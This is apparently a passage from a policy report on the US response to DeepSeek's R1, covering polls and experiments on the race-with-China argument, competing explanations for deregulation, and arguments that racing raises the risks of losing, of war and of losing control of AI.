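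RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or more. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that this worry comes from people's views of China in general. Interest in American leadership persisted in June 2026, when only 22 percent of the 3,488 adults surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) called it not too important or not at all important.

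None of these questions required people to choose between safety and a lead, but other pollsters' questions did. Seven months before R1, TIME reported such a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar question that Fox News asked in December 2025. A polling company asked another in April 2026 for Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

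| Poll | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | Safety restrictions, or outpacing China | 50% to 23% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Registered voters | Careful development, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if China might take the lead, or looser rules | Majority for stricter rules |

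In polls taken before and after R1, more people chose caution than speed. The polls used different wording, so they can't show whether R1 changed opinions, and a respondent who prefers "careful" development may not have any particular law in mind. But they give no sign that voters were demanding looser rules. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result, though the survey's sponsor was a campaign by artists and other creative workers who want limits on AI.

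The preference extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries judged proposed rules whose features varied at random, so the effect of each feature could be measured separately. In every country, people preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation.

Rivalry with China can also be an argument for regulation. In a poll dated two days after R1's release, the AI Policy Institute presented supporters' argument that cybersecurity requirements for AI would protect against "foreign adversaries like China" and opponents' argument that they were burdensome and would deter innovation. Sixty-four percent of respondents agreed with the supporters, the same share among Democrats and Republicans, and 15 percent agreed with the opponents (AIPI, 2025).

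### Experiments on the race argument

An experiment that shows different messages to randomly chosen groups can separate a message's effect from the views people already held, which a poll can't do.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by a research group then based at Oxford, describes one such test. All participants read that an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read an article in which a national security official urged America to invest heavily to stay ahead of China, while others read a warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The official's message had little effect on views. Musk's warning reduced agreement with investing more in military AI by 27 percent. The test covered military spending and cooperation with China, but not rules for AI developers. Because all participants had already read about the arms race, it may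 also have understated the effect of hearing about China for the first time.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, reported a stronger effect in an older poll, in which opinion on rapid American AI development shifted after people considered the threat of Chinese leadership. Hearing an argument for one side often moves people towards that side for a while, and a partisan sponsor has a reason to choose a persuasive argument.

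In China, experimenters reminded internet users of the technological rivalry with America, or of American sanctions on Chinese companies. Both reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, according to *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*. This is some evidence that rivalry can reduce caution towards companies at home, though data sharing is a very different issue from AI safety.

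*International Competition and Technological Preferences*, by Zhang and Zu, reports a pilot study that asked 199 Americans whether the government should restrict or encourage the use of a technology. The study varied where the technology came from. For some participants the technology was AI, with ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples. Advanced domestic technology scored 3.5 on average and advanced technology from a competitor scored 2.6, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but an effect of this kind would help explain why bans on DeepSeek are popular.

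In *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, Cheng (2026) proposes that the same nationalist feeling can make people both reject foreign AI and support innovation at home. If so, an event like R1 could lead to both bans on Chinese products and looser rules for American ones. None of these experiments tests that combination among the officials and legislators who write the rules.

### What else could explain the response

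The shrinking American lead is only one possible reason for the response to R1. The table lists four others and says what each predicts.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence that would help test it |
|---|---|---|
| The lead looked smaller | Rules loosen after gains by hostile rivals, but not after similar gains by friendly countries | Reactions to equally strong models from different countries |
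| The administration had already chosen acceleration | Policy would have been much the same without R1 | Drafts from before and after 27 January 2025 |
| R1 revealed little new danger | Officials become alarmed when a model has a new dangerous ability, wherever it comes from | Reactions to models with such abilities |
| The market loss set the agenda | Officials speak up when shares fall, and speak about the economy | Reactions to strong Chinese models that did not move markets |
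| Companies used the moment to lobby | Policy follows companies' requests, including ones that have little to do with China | Records of meetings, and requests made before R1 |

The choice the administration made before the market fell explains most of the change in federal policy. It doesn't explain why Democrats such as Schumer, who had opposed much of Trump's programme, also described R1 mainly as a challenge from China. The administration's alarm over Mythos in 2026 also showed that it was not committed to acceleration in all circumstances.

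That alarm fits the view that R1 revealed little new danger. Federal officials had shown no public alarm about o1, which was roughly as capable, and R1 later did poorly in hacking tests. On this view, it was reasonable for officials to say little about catastrophic misuse in January 2025. But they had less reason to ignore R1's open weights, which gave new information about how quickly such abilities could spread. A government could have prepared for stronger open models before one became dangerous.

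The market loss best explains the timing, because most senior politicians who commented on R1 did so on or after the day of the fall. The Navy had already warned its staff, so at least some officials had noticed DeepSeek before then. The loss also helps to explain why Trump talked about costs and competition. It explains less about policy, because a fall in chip shares is not in itself a reason to drop safety rules.

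Lobbying is harder to assess because companies were already invoking competition with China before R1. During Biden's presidency, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, described how industry used the race with China to resist antitrust and privacy rules and to seek public money. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says it is an open secret in Washington that one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. R1 made the argument more persuasive, and OpenAI relied on it in its submission. But the companies' influence was limited. The action plan did not give OpenAI the copyright protection it wanted, and the attempt to bar state AI laws failed in Congress.

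Mistral's Magistral, a French model, came close to R1 in mathematics, apparently without causing alarm in Washington. The race model predicts this reaction when the American lead shrinks relative to a country towards which the United States feels little enmity. This is a weak test of the race model, however, because Magistral came out later than R1 and was further from the frontier, so it would probably have attracted little attention wherever it came from. A better test would give congressional staff identical descriptions of a new AI model, vary only its country of origin, and ask whether American developers should have to test their own models before release.

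These explanations can all be partly true. The earlier choice explains the direction of federal policy better than the shrinking lead does, since that direction hardly changed. The shrinking lead better explains why the policy became easier to defend and why people outside the administration used similar language.

### The argument against racing

Whatever caused the response, its defenders claimed that faster development would make America safer. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that it depends on three false assumptions.

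The first is that a lead will last. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. R1 supports his point, because o1's lead in mathematics had lasted about four months. Someone who expects AI systems to speed up AI research could answer that a lead of even a few months might become decisive. But the same evidence is also a problem for Abiri, because American rules can do little about a dangerous ability that developers elsewhere reproduce within months. Domestic safety rules would then have to be combined with international agreements and better defences.

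The second assumption is that regulation slows companies down a great deal. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage innovation, relying partly on research into environmental regulation. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. The comparison with AI is useful but imperfect, because a three-month delay matters much less to a carmaker than to an AI developer whose lead is three to six months. Reporting test results would take a developer little time, but waiting for official approval could take a lot.

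The third is that deregulation improves national security overall. Abiri thinks deregulation leaves countries more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, biological weapons later, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. He takes these three periods from Amodei's 2023 congressional testimony, so the two worry about similar dangers, although Amodei puts much more faith in an American lead.

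In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung group the dangers differently. A country that races may lose to its rival, the race may start a war, or humanity may lose control of AI systems far more intelligent than people. They argue that war becomes more likely partly because AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides may think they would win. A country may also strike first if it fears that its rival's AI will soon be able to find its nuclear submarines. They acknowledge that others doubt this, including the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence.

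They also point out that in 2024 a congressional commission on China had recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build artificial general intelligence. The idea of a race was well established in Washington before R1. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet set on racing to superintelligence and want the United States to avoid provoking it into it. RUSI described most of China's AI industry in early 2025 as more interested in practical products, but named DeepSeek as an exception because it was pursuing general intelligence. R1 is therefore poor evidence of what the Chinese government or the rest of the industry intended.

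### Falling behind as a safety risk

Supporters of racing reply that losing to an authoritarian state would itself be a safety disaster. The winner might use powerful AI to dominate other countries and repress its own people, and might take fewer precautions than an American developer. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 43 percent of the voters it calls the "New Majority" and 42 percent of those it calls the "Left Minority" agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to safety than rapid development in America. The poll also found that 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI.

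In the race model, this reply is a claim that enmity is high. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, half the level it would choose at an enmity of 0.5. If the supporters are right about how bad a Chinese victory would be, they have a reason to accept a greater chance of disaster, but being right doesn't reduce that chance. Their belief also makes the race more dangerous if China feels the same way about America.

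Rendall and colleagues take seriously the danger of being overtaken, the first of their three risks, but argue that racing doesn't guarantee an American victory and adds the other two risks. Their argument is weaker if China is going to race whatever America does, because American restraint would then do more to change who wins than to prevent the race. Evidence about China's plans therefore matters more to this disagreement than R1's test scores do.

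The reply also supports some policies better than others. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to restrict chip sales and to protect its companies' unreleased models from theft. It has much less reason to stop asking those companies for the results of their safety tests, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's order.
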